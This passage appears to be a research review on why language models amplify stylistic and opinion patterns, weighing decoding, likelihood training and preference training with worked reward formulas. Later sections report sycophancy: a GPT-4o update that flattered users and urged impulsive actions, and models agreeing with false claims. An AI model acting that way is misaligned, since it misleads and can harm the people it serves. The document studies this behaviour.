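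Style also changes little with temperature. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* finds no systematic difference in style between temperatures of 0 and 1. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), a classifier for machine-written text became only modestly less accurate as the temperature of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.3 to 1. The variety of the text's vocabulary was the most useful feature for the classifier at every temperature.

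Some results suggest that decoding contributes to amplification. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) reports that the link between pronouns and gender stereotypes in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B weakened at higher temperatures, but only when no earlier pronoun in the prompt had suggested a gender.

When temperature has little effect, the model probably already favours one option strongly. If one of two options has a probability of 99% at a temperature of 1, it still has 91% at a temperature of 2. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) describes a model that gave the highest possible rating of a person's ability every time a sentence contained "only", while people's ratings varied. The model's answers changed very little at temperatures from 0 to 2. More randomness would not necessarily have made them more like people's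 answers, because repeated samples from one model don't reproduce real differences of opinion between people. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) finds that when the model Phi-3 answered as people from different social groups, its answers varied less than those of real respondents, even at high temperatures.

The size of some excesses is also evidence against decoding as the cause. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 could make a two-token phrase at most 1.23 times as probable after the same preceding text, far less than the 116-fold excess that Graphite reports for "this matters". A low temperature could increase a rare phrase's probability by much more, but only where its tokens were already among the most probable options.

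Decoding alone cannot explain why models differ under the same settings, because it can only magnify differences that already exist in their probabilities. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias, found that two families of models responded differently to the same changes in temperature. The study suggests that post-training had already sharpened one family's probabilities, much as a low temperature would, while the Qwen models kept more of their uncertainty. If so, the same arithmetic may still apply to assistants, with the sharpening built into the model, and preference training is a likely source of it.

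Users of several recent models can no longer sharpen the probabilities themselves. In the forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a developer reports that OpenAI's API rejects any temperature except the default of 1. According to Braintrust, which makes software for AI developers, GPT-5.1 and later versions accept other temperatures only when reasoning is off. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and nucleus settings, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. An excess in these models must therefore come from their own probabilities, the prompt, or decoding settings that the model's developer applies and users cannot see.

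## Imperfect learning under likelihood training

A model can get human rates wrong even under plain sampling, because its training text is finite and a network of limited size can't represent every pattern in it. Such errors would explain amplification only if they tended to make common things more common. Likelihood training mostly has the opposite effect, spreading probability over things that people rarely or never write. The exceptions are models that overfit a small dataset and errors that reinforce themselves as a text gets longer.

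### Why likelihood training spreads probability

The loss depends only on the probability that the model assigns to what people wrote. Assigning too little probability to something people write therefore raises the loss a lot, while assigning some to things nobody writes raises it only by leaving less for what people do write. Suppose half of all writers end a letter one way and half another. A model that uses one ending 99% of the time and the other 1% has a loss 1.61 nats above the minimum, although all its letters look human. A model that uses each ending in a quarter of its letters and finishes the other half with gibberish has a lower loss, only 0.69 nats above the minimum.

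Limited capacity has a similar effect. Suppose writers choose "he" 90% of the time in one context and 10% of the time in another, equally common context. A network that can't tell the two contexts apart minimizes its loss by giving "he" a probability of 50% in both. This matches the overall rate but loses the association between each context and the word.

This tendency is quite general. Take a model whose loss on unseen human text would not fall at any other temperature. Setting the slope of the loss with respect to temperature to zero gives, on average over human contexts,

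model's entropy = model's loss = entropy of human text + KL

where entropy is the average surprise of the next token under plain sampling. Any error that remains therefore shows up as extra randomness. In the example with "he", the human entropy is 0.325 nats, the KL divergence is 0.368, and the model's entropy is their sum, 0.693. Braverman and colleagues prove a similar equality for whole texts.

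The equality holds only on average, so a model can be too random overall and still overuse a particular phrase. The equality fails for a model that has overfitted its training data. Such a model is overconfident on new text, where raising its temperature would lower its loss.

### Rare sentences and garbled ones

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, used an artificial language. They trained a model with GPT-2's architecture on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output as the language to learn. They trained new models on a million sentences it generated, then compared the new models' probabilities for 500,000 further sentences with the true ones. The new models underestimated the probability of these sentences, especially the rarest ones.

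Any imperfect model shows an average shortfall in this test, because the average gap between the true and model log probabilities of sentences drawn from the language is the KL divergence, which is positive whenever the two distributions differ. More informatively, LeBrun and colleagues found no excess among the most probable sentences. The missing probability had gone to garbled text. The model gave too much probability to test sentences that they had heavily altered by repeatedly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the shortfall, but the improvement levelled off.

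These models are small by present standards, and the artificial language may have less structure than a real one. But the errors were larger when the researchers made the language more predictable, so more structure might make the errors worse.

Spreading of this kind can still lead to amplification if something removes the garbled text. Suppose half of human sentences are ordinary and half unusual, and a model produces the ordinary ones 10% less often than humans do and the unusual ones 50% less often. Its output is then 45% ordinary, 25% unusual and 30% garbled. If a decoding rule filters out the garbled sentences, 64% of the remaining sentences are ordinary, compared with 50% of human sentences.

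### Repeated answers and the collision ratio

Skobelev and colleagues ask whether imperfect learning makes a model's outputs more alike than people's. They measure this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

C(p) = Σ pᵢ²

The collision ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by that of the people it should represent. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means the model's answers are too varied. For a model trained many times on different samples of the data, the average ratio is

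average R = 1 + [ variance + squared bias + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ ] / C(p)

Here bᵢ, the bias for answer i, is the model's average probability across training runs minus the human probability. The variance measures how much the model's probabilities differ from run to run. The last term in the brackets, the alignment term, is positive if the bias favours answers that are already popular. The table applies the formula to a question that people answer 60% to 40%, so C(p) is 0.52.

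| Model's probability for the popular answer | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Average R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in every run | 0 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| 70% in every run | 0 | 0.02 | +0.04 | 1.12 |
| 50% in half the runs, 70% in the others | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1.04 |

Variance and squared bias are never negative, so only the alignment term can make a model more varied than people. In the last row, the runs give the right probability on average, but a typical run still repeats itself more than people do. The ratio does not show which answer the model favors more than people do, so a model that reversed a 60% to 40% human split would still have a ratio of 1.

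Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence, so a divergence of 0.01 nats limits the difference to 0.1. Like the limits on a property's rate, this one weakens over long texts. At 0.02 nats per token, the divergence reaches 1 nat after 50 tokens, and the limit no longer rules out any difference.

The researchers tested the formula on two synthetic languages whose true probabilities they knew, training 10,000 small models on each. In one language, the models started from random parameters, and their probabilities were at first spread too evenly. The alignment term stayed negative for every training set size. Models trained on the smallest sets were more varied than the language, but most of the others were more repetitive.

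In the other language, the models had first learned to favour 32 common tokens. After fine-tuning on 500 sequences, their average ratio was about 4.5, almost entirely because of variance between runs. The alignment term was positive only between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences and never accounted for more than 31% of the excess.

This seems to contradict the finding that models spread probability too widely, but overfitting is a likely reason for the difference. The models in this second language trained for 4,000 steps however little data they had, whereas LeBrun and colleagues kept the version of each model with the lowest loss on held-out text. A model that has memorised 500 examples will assign high probability to whatever those examples happened to contain.

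### Fine-tuning on survey answers and code

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned four small instruction-trained models on answers to three opinion surveys, two covering the United States and one, the World Values Survey, covering many countries. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so decoding did not affect the results. The table gives the range of the median collision ratio across the three surveys.

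| Model | Before fine-tuning | Highest during the sweep of training sizes | Largest training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.05 to 2.42 | 1.92 to 1.95 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 to 2.92 | 2.19 to 2.72 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 to 2.02 | 1.18 to 1.97 | 1.00 to 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 to 1.10 | 1.34 to 2.22 | 0.99 to 1.02 |

With more than roughly 3,000 examples, every median was within 10% of the human level. With less data, fine-tuning could move a model away from that level. Qwen3.5 2B started close to the human level on one of the American surveys, rose to 2.22 and then recovered. The models learned which answers people give as well as how varied those answers are. The median distance between the model's answers and the human ones, measured as the share of probability that would have to move to make them equal, fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11.

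The models had already gone through post-training, and they had to imitate groups of respondents whose answers they may never have seen in this form, so the high starting ratios are not evidence that likelihood training on web text causes collapse. The experiment does show that more likelihood training, on enough of the right data, removes the excess.

For code, the human baseline was Python solutions that people had submitted to programming contests. Identical programs are rare, so the measure was the average similarity of program structure. On the same problems before and after fine-tuning, Gemma 3 4B went from 1.64 to 0.97 times the human level, Qwen3.5 2B from 0.74 to 0.92, and Qwen3.5 4B from 0.84 to 1.00. Gemma 2 2B was near the human level throughout. Qwen3.5 4B was too repetitive on surveys but too varied on code, so the direction of the error isn't a fixed property of a model. Its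 starting figure for code is uncertain, because only 13.5% of its programs before fine-tuning were valid Python and the measure excludes the rest.

### When classifiers amplify a bias

Experiments on image classifiers show more directly how learning can strengthen an association. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) assigned the classes in standard image datasets to two arbitrary labels, then inverted images with one label more often than images with the other. A network could therefore guess an image's label from whether it was inverted, without recognising the object.

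The networks amplified this link most early in training, when they had learned to detect the inversion but not yet the objects. When the roles were swapped, so that the label was easier to detect than the inversion, the networks weakened the link early in training instead. Networks with very low or very high capacity amplified it more than those in between. Once the training set reached a certain size, more data reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced little amplification, probably because the networks had not learned the bias at all.

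These results apply only partly to text generators, because Hall and colleagues counted only each network's most likely label. Always choosing the likelier label exaggerates a majority even when the network has learned the right probabilities, as in Taori and Hashimoto's example of nurses and doctors. Much of the early amplification may therefore come from this rule, which corresponds to greedy decoding.

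An overconfident network, such as one that assigns 95% probability where it should assign 80%, amplifies the link under plain sampling too. Hall and colleagues found that amplification and overconfidence rose together in their higher-capacity networks. Overconfidence is a weaker explanation for language models, because Nakkiran and colleagues found that nearly all base models had about the right confidence in their direct answers.

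*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) separates the effect of choosing the most likely label from errors in learning. It proves that even the most accurate classifier possible can predict the majority class more often than it occurs. If 75% of cases belong to one class and the evidence in each case is weak, the best classifier may assign nearly all of them to that class. Sampling labels from the correct probabilities would remove this excess.

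Their other mechanism is a true learning error. When data are scarce, training by gradient descent, the usual method of small repeated adjustments, gives too much weight to weak clues. If more of these clues point to one class than to the other, their combined weight tips the prediction towards it, even when the classes are equally common. The effect shrank as Leino and colleagues increased the training data from 100 examples to 1,000. A language model might also overweight weak clues in a rare context, where several details each suggest a man only slightly. Neither study tested this, and Hall and colleagues leave language modelling to future work. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) describes the mechanism behind amplification in classifiers as not fully clear.

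Reliance on easy clues can harm people even when no overall rate changes. Suppose that 80% of the mechanics in a body of text are men, and that an earlier sentence always establishes the mechanic's gender, but a model can't use that sentence. The model's loss is lowest if it writes "he" 80% of the time, regardless of the mechanic's gender. The overall share of men is then correct, but the model gets the gender wrong for 80% of the women and only 20% of the men. Comparing pronouns within matched contexts would reveal this error, which an overall count would miss.

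### The dispute over repetition

Repetition is the best-known case in which researchers blame the likelihood objective itself. Welleck and colleagues trained a network on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by always choosing the most probable next token. In its continuations, 44.2% of the four-word sequences repeated an earlier one, compared with 0.6% in human text. They argue that the likelihood loss puts too little weight on which token ranks first, and that it is never computed on the model's own output.

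Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty for giving probability to words that have already appeared:

loss = −ln p(next token) − α Σ ln(1 − p(c))

The sum covers every earlier token c in the context unless it is also the next token, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A later stage of training also penalises repeated phrases in the model's own continuations. Together, the two penalties reduced repetition to 5.8% under greedy decoding. Under beam search, repetition fell from 52.3% to 1.3%, and crowdworkers preferred the new continuations to the old ones in 82% of comparisons.

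Another of their results supports the objection to the likelihood loss. Adding only the penalty for repeated phrases cut repetition under greedy choice to 13.7%, while perplexity barely changed (25.4, compared with 25.6 without it). Two models can therefore have almost the same loss and repeat themselves at very different rates.

The evidence that decoding is to blame comes from the same paper's appendix. Under nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, the original model's repetition fell from 44.2% to 1.5% with no change to its training. That is still about two and a half times the human rate, but nucleus sampling removes improbable tokens, so some of the remaining excess may also come from decoding. Welleck and colleagues report no results for plain sampling, but in the GPT-2 tests by Holtzman and colleagues, plain samples ended in loops no more often than human text.

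Welleck and colleagues also found that the model's most probable next word had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 63% of the time, compared with 49% for the word people wrote. Always choosing the most probable word would raise the repetition rate even for a perfect model, because a word that has just appeared is often the most probable one. When the researchers used nucleus sampling instead, the next word was a repeat 46% of the time, slightly below the human rate.

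*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) also faults the objective, but for a different reason. It argues that cross-entropy treats a repeated wrong token the same as an irrelevant one, although repeats need a heavier penalty. But likelihood training already penalizes any excess in a model's rates, including an excess of repeated words, until they match the rates in the training text.

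Unlikelihood training pushes repetition below the human rate. Suppose that in some context people repeat a particular earlier word half the time and otherwise write a new one. With α = 1, the unlikelihood loss is lowest when the model repeats the word only a third of the time. Consistent with this, the model with both penalties repeated 0.07% of its four-word sequences under nucleus sampling, about a tenth of the human rate. The method makes greedy choice and beam search usable by moving the model's probabilities away from the human ones, which makes them wrong for plain sampling.

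### How small errors build up

Even a small error at each word can ruin a long text, because the model continues from its own mistakes. In an extreme example from Braverman and colleagues, a model imitates people perfectly, except that at each word it has a small chance of switching permanently to random words. A 1 in 1,000 chance adds only about 0.001 nats per word to the loss on human text, yet 63% of the model's 1,000-word texts would end in gibberish.

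Compounding can also amplify a property that makes itself more likely to recur. Suppose that in human text, a phrase appears in 1% of paragraphs when the previous paragraph lacks it and in 20% when the previous paragraph contains it. Over a long text, about 1.2% of paragraphs will contain the phrase. If a model doubles both rates, the share rises to 3.2%, or 2.6 times the human level. The base model that wrote "Deborah" 308 times in one output may have been in a loop of this kind.

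On average, however, measured drift is towards randomness. Besides GPT-2, Braverman and colleagues tested three older models, whose perplexity on their own long outputs was 1.2 to 1.7 times their perplexity on human text. The researchers reduced the drift in one of these models by adjusting the probability of each word according to how uncertain the model would be about the word after it. This lowered the perplexity of the model's long outputs by nearly 20 points.

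Cao and colleagues suggest that rare tokens cause the drift. In their simplified theory, a model loses its way after producing a token that it saw only once in training. The chance of producing one falls with the number of training tokens m in proportion to

m^(1/a − 1)

where a measures how quickly token frequencies fall from the most common token to the rarest. For ordinary text a is close to 1, so the chance hardly falls, because a larger collection keeps bringing in new rare tokens. For programming-contest code a is about 1.5, and a thousand times as much data would cut the chance to a tenth. The measured drift fits this pattern, since it improved with model size much faster on code than on text, but the researchers had only one code dataset and two text datasets.

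Developers usually control this drift by discarding improbable tokens, which concentrates the probabilities. Imperfect learning may therefore contribute to amplification mainly by giving developers a reason to do this. Cao and colleagues prove that another procedure could remove the drift without raising the loss if it could predict how uncertain the rest of the text would be after each candidate token, but their version is too slow to use.

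## Training on human preferences

Preference training rewards a model for writing what judges prefer, and even a slight preference for a feature can make it many times more common in the model's output. This is the most direct explanation when an assistant overuses a feature but its base model does not. The mathematics is clear, but the evidence about what judges reward is uneven. In one well-documented model family, most of the variety in the output disappeared before preference training began.

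### How a reward changes a rate

Preference training looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability for an answer y, p(y) the trained model's probability and r(y) the reward. The quantity to maximise is

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / p₀(y))

The second sum is a KL divergence, averaged here over the trained model's own answers instead of human text, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rearranging the terms gives

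β ln Z − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / p*(y)), with p*(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities p* add up to one. Z doesn't depend on the trained model, and the KL divergence in the second term is lowest when p equals p*. The best possible model is therefore p*, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results.

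If answers with some property all score a fixed amount higher than answers without it, then

new odds = old odds × e^(advantage/β)

A property found in 1% of answers has odds of 1 to 99. An advantage of 3β multiplies those odds by about 20, which raises the rate to about 17%.

| Rate in the starting model | Disadvantage of 3β | Advantage of β | Advantage of 3β | Advantage of 5β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
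| 1% | 0.05% | 2.7% | 17% | 60% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 23% | 69% | 94% |
| 40% | 3% | 64% | 93% | 99% |

In the usual reward model, a difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers one answer to the other. The formula then becomes

new odds = old odds × (judges' odds)^(1/β)

If the starting model gives two answers equally often, 60% of judges prefer the first, and β is 0.1, the judges' odds in favor of the first answer are 1.5 to 1. Raising 1.5 to the power 1/β, which is 10, gives odds of about 58 to 1, so the model that maximizes the training objective gives the first answer 98% of the time. Training almost eliminates the answer that 40% of judges prefer, even though the reward model represents the judges' split correctly.

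Skobelev and colleagues note that the same formula describes the optimum for direct preference optimization. Training may stop well short of this optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

### A preference for familiar text

Judges may also favour text simply because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and link it to psychological findings that people like what they have met before and find easy to process. They model the reward as an answer's merit plus a bonus for being probable under the base model:

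r(y) = merit(y) + α ln p₀(y)

Putting this into the formula for the best model gives

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(merit(y)/β)

Among answers of equal merit, the result is the same as sampling complete answers at a temperature of β/(α + β). If α equals β, that temperature is 0.5. If the starting model told three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the trained model would tell the most common one 66% of the time and the least common one 11% of the time. With a larger α, the model would tell one joke nearly every time. The paper's example is a model that gave the same pun about a mugged coffee five times in a row.

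To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more probable under a base model, with an estimated α of 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more probable.

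The size of the effect is harder to establish because the estimates use the log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 per token is equivalent to about 0.003 for the whole answer. The equivalent temperature would be 0.97 if β is 0.1, which is hardly any sharpening, but 0.26 if β is 0.001.

Typicality bias would amplify what is already common, such as a majority opinion or the most familiar joke. Because "tapestry" is rare in human text, typicality bias can't easily explain why models overuse it, and training would have to reward the word separately.

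Some of the lost variety can be recovered. When the researchers asked for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer, creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports the same contrast for prompts that ask for a random choice among equal options. More than 94% of the replies named the same option. For some prompts, the gap between the scores of the favoured option and its rival exceeded 14 nats, which makes the favoured option over a million times as probable, and still about 1,100 times as probable at a temperature of 2. The paper traces this to post-training, though not to preference training in particular.

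### Why the penalty doesn't preserve variety

The KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, so it might seem to protect variety. Without the penalty, a model trained to the optimum would give only its highest-scoring answers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* describes this collapse as a flaw of standard reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with the penalty, every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability, and concludes that the model cannot collapse.

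But the probability of a lower-scoring answer can be negligible. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider two answers that start equally probable and differ in reward by 0.1. At a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the best model makes the higher-scoring answer more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

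Equal rewards don't restore variety either. If a math problem has two correct solutions and the starting model gives one 15 times as often as the other, a reward of 1 for any correct answer leaves that ratio at 15, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues propose adding a bonus for rarer good answers, just large enough to make all answers above a chosen quality equally probable. Their method increases variety but wouldn't reproduce human rates, because people don't use all good answers equally often.

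A real network may do worse than the formula because it can't represent the ideal probabilities exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines rewards of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. The ideal is the starting model with the invalid answers removed. If a network can't reach that ideal and the penalty for departing from the starting model is weak, training tends towards a few reliably valid answers. This is because a small gain in validity then outweighs a large departure from the starting model.

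### Overused words and the people who rate them

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether judges' tastes could explain the vocabulary of assistants. They cut 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 in half and had the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue them. The instruction-trained version used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base model. It used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often as the base model, though the base model's rate of 0.6 per million appears to reflect at most one occurrence. The instruction-trained model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the abstracts' human authors had.

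This agrees with the comparison of Llama 3 models by Reinhart and colleagues, and it has the same limitation, which is that the two versions also differ in supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward consider fine-tuning an unlikely source of overused words, but the stories about Elias and his lighthouse show that example answers can teach a model a habit.

They therefore tested the judges directly. The instruction-trained Llama wrote hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts from keywords, and the researchers selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of the suspect words and the other had few. They left out versions with notorious words such as "realm". The researchers recruited 400 people in Africa and Southeast Asia because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. They excluded nearly half of these people, mostly for failing attention checks, which left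 4,039 ratings. Raters preferred the version with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

A preference this small could be enough under the reward formula. A 52.4% win rate corresponds to odds of 1.10 to 1. The best model would use the preferred wording about 2.6 times as often with a β of 0.1, and about 120 times as often with a β of 0.02, which is close to the excess that Graphite reports for "this matters". But the abstracts in each pair differed in many words, so any single word would have a smaller advantage.

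The preference is also uncertain. Juzek and Ward's figures put the win rate only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which is not a significant difference. The highly significant result they report comes from testing whether the win rate differs from zero, in a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. Raters also chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, and 54.5% of the time when it didn't. They may have come to associate "nuanced" with chatbots, in which case ratings from 2025 can't show what earlier judges liked.

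### Biases in reward models

The assistant learns from the reward model's scores, which can differ from the human judgements the reward model was trained on. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. Four reward models and a group of people chose between the answers in each pair. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in about 40% of cases. On average, having more of a feature correlated positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

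A possible source appears in 2,500 examples from the data used to train all four models. When only one of two answers used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model could learn from these choices that jargon is good in itself. But people rejected much of the jargon in the test pairs, perhaps because the rewritten answers contained far more of it than ordinary answers do.

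Reward models chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, but they disagreed with people on only about 15% of these pairs, so people must have preferred the list in most pairs too. The reward models' choices were also close to people's when the answers differed in how much they agreed with the user. But three commercial language models acting as judges picked the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who replace human judges with language models could therefore reward sycophancy that people wouldn't.

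*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) shows how such a bias reaches the assistant. In one example, a reward model scores two explanations of why leaves change colour. The longer one, which has bold text and a made-up "autumn hormone", scores 0.016 points higher. When developers use a reward model to label pairs for direct preference optimization, they treat the higher-scoring response as the preferred one, even when its lead is this small.

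Researchers trained Llama 3 8B on pairs labelled by different reward models, keeping the prompts and candidate answers the same. Its answers became 11% longer with one reward model and 20% longer with another. When the researchers subtracted a length penalty from the first reward model's scores, the answers became 20% shorter than before training. Only the scoring had changed, so this is strong evidence that the reward can move a property in either direction.

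Newer reward models can err in the opposite direction from older ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that several recent models penalise long answers so much that they sometimes prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. All five models they tested also preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Removing a single direction from the models' internal activity reduced the biases about length and confidence, but sycophancy was hard to reduce this way.

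### Sycophancy before and after preference training

The first large test of sycophancy found it even in base models, which is evidence against preference training as the cause. Perez and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's models questions from invented users who described themselves and their opinions, then measured how often the models favoured the answer that matched the user's view. Larger models did so more often, and the amount of reinforcement learning made little difference, even when there was none. Perez and colleagues suggested that the models had learned this from online discussions, where people often talk to others who share their views.

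In *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of these tests on OpenAI's models and got a different result. After a correction to the prompt, the base model davinci agreed with the user 56.7% of the time and the newer davinci-002 52.6%, where 50% would mean no effect. In an earlier run, the post-trained models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 agreed 95% and 93% of the time. Only text-davinci-003 had gone through reinforcement learning, so other kinds of post-training can also increase agreement with the user.

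Readers of the post suggested that the conflict might come from a difference in method. Perez and colleagues had counted how often the agreeing answer was the more probable one, while nostalgebraist had averaged the probabilities. Counting, like greedy decoding, can exaggerate a slight lean, but nostalgebraist's results barely changed when the analysis was repeated that way. Another reader suspected that Anthropic's "zero steps" model had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, which Perez denied. The disagreement may reflect a real difference between the two companies' models. In either case, the results concern what post-training adds and don't show whether base models agree more than people do.

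People reward agreement when they judge answers. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that several commercial assistants were sycophantic and that people comparing answers were more likely to prefer those that matched the user's views. Cheng and colleagues' participants also rated approving replies more highly.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes a model agree with false claims more often. If the KL penalty is strong, agreement rises when agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. If the penalty is weak, the highest-scoring answers matter most, so the average may not predict whether agreement rises.

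Suppose that half of a starting model's answers agree with a user's false claim and the other half correct it. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 90% score 0 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, score 3. Corrections score higher on average (1 against 0.3). If the penalty for departing from the starting model has a weight β of 2, training lowers agreement from 50% to 45%. If β is 0.5, training raises agreement to 85%, because the charming answers become much more common. A developer who checked only the average scores would expect agreement to fall in both cases.

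Shapira and colleagues also show that the change is small when the starting model nearly always gives the same kind of answer, because training then has few other kinds of answer to reinforce. In their experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tested. They derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops preference training from increasing it.

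The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, was that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the main reward. Some testers had found the model slightly "off", but users in trials liked it, which persuaded OpenAI to release the update, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

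The reward formula shows how reweighting could have this effect. Suppose that β is 0.1, the starting model flatters in 20% of its answers, candid answers score 0.2 points higher on the main reward, and flattering ones score 0.5 points higher on user ratings. Flattery then falls to 6% if user ratings make up 10% of the total reward, but rises to 36% if they make up 40%. OpenAI's explanation is consistent with this, but the company made more than one change at once, and its explanation doesn't separate their effects.

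### The goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, and traces the habit to a specific reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase became hard to miss with GPT-5.4.

ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, and the one named "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was about 78 times as frequent with the Nerdy personality as without it. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference.

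The investigators then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with these words. The words happened to occur in answers that scored well for playfulness, so the reward favored them, although nobody had intended this.

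The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI also found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Some of the model's own outputs had become training examples, so each model generation can pass a rewarded habit on to the next.

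OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.4 used these words less once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it used them more than GPT-5.4 did, even without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress them.

OpenAI gives no human rate for "goblin", only changes over time and differences between settings, so the case doesn't strictly measure amplification. OpenAI also doesn't report training the same model without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the cleanest test. Still, the clustering in one personality, the scores and the spread during training all suggest that the reward encouraged the habit. A reward that only one company uses would also produce a habit that only its models have, like most of the tells that Graphite found.

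### Lower rates and earlier losses of variety

The formula also predicts the low toxicity of assistants. When judges mark down insults, insults get a negative advantage and become less common. Preference training raises the rate of what the reward favours and lowers the rate of what it penalises, so a property's frequency in human text isn't enough to predict whether training will amplify or reduce it.

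The timing of the changes is a more serious difficulty. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks three versions of Olmo 3 7B, all trained from the same base model. Think was trained to reason step by step before answering, Instruct was trained to answer directly, and RL-Zero skipped both fine-tuning and preference training. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the variety that remained after each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

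| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | 93% |

Preference training removed much of the Instruct model's variety but very little of the Think model's, most of which was already gone. Fine-tuning can also increase variety. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned model, and further fine-tuning on broader data raised its variety from 38% to 62% of the base level. Reinforcement learning used checkable tasks and, for Think, no KL penalty. In theory, training without this penalty can make variety collapse completely, but Think's variety rose slightly, so training evidently stopped far from that point.

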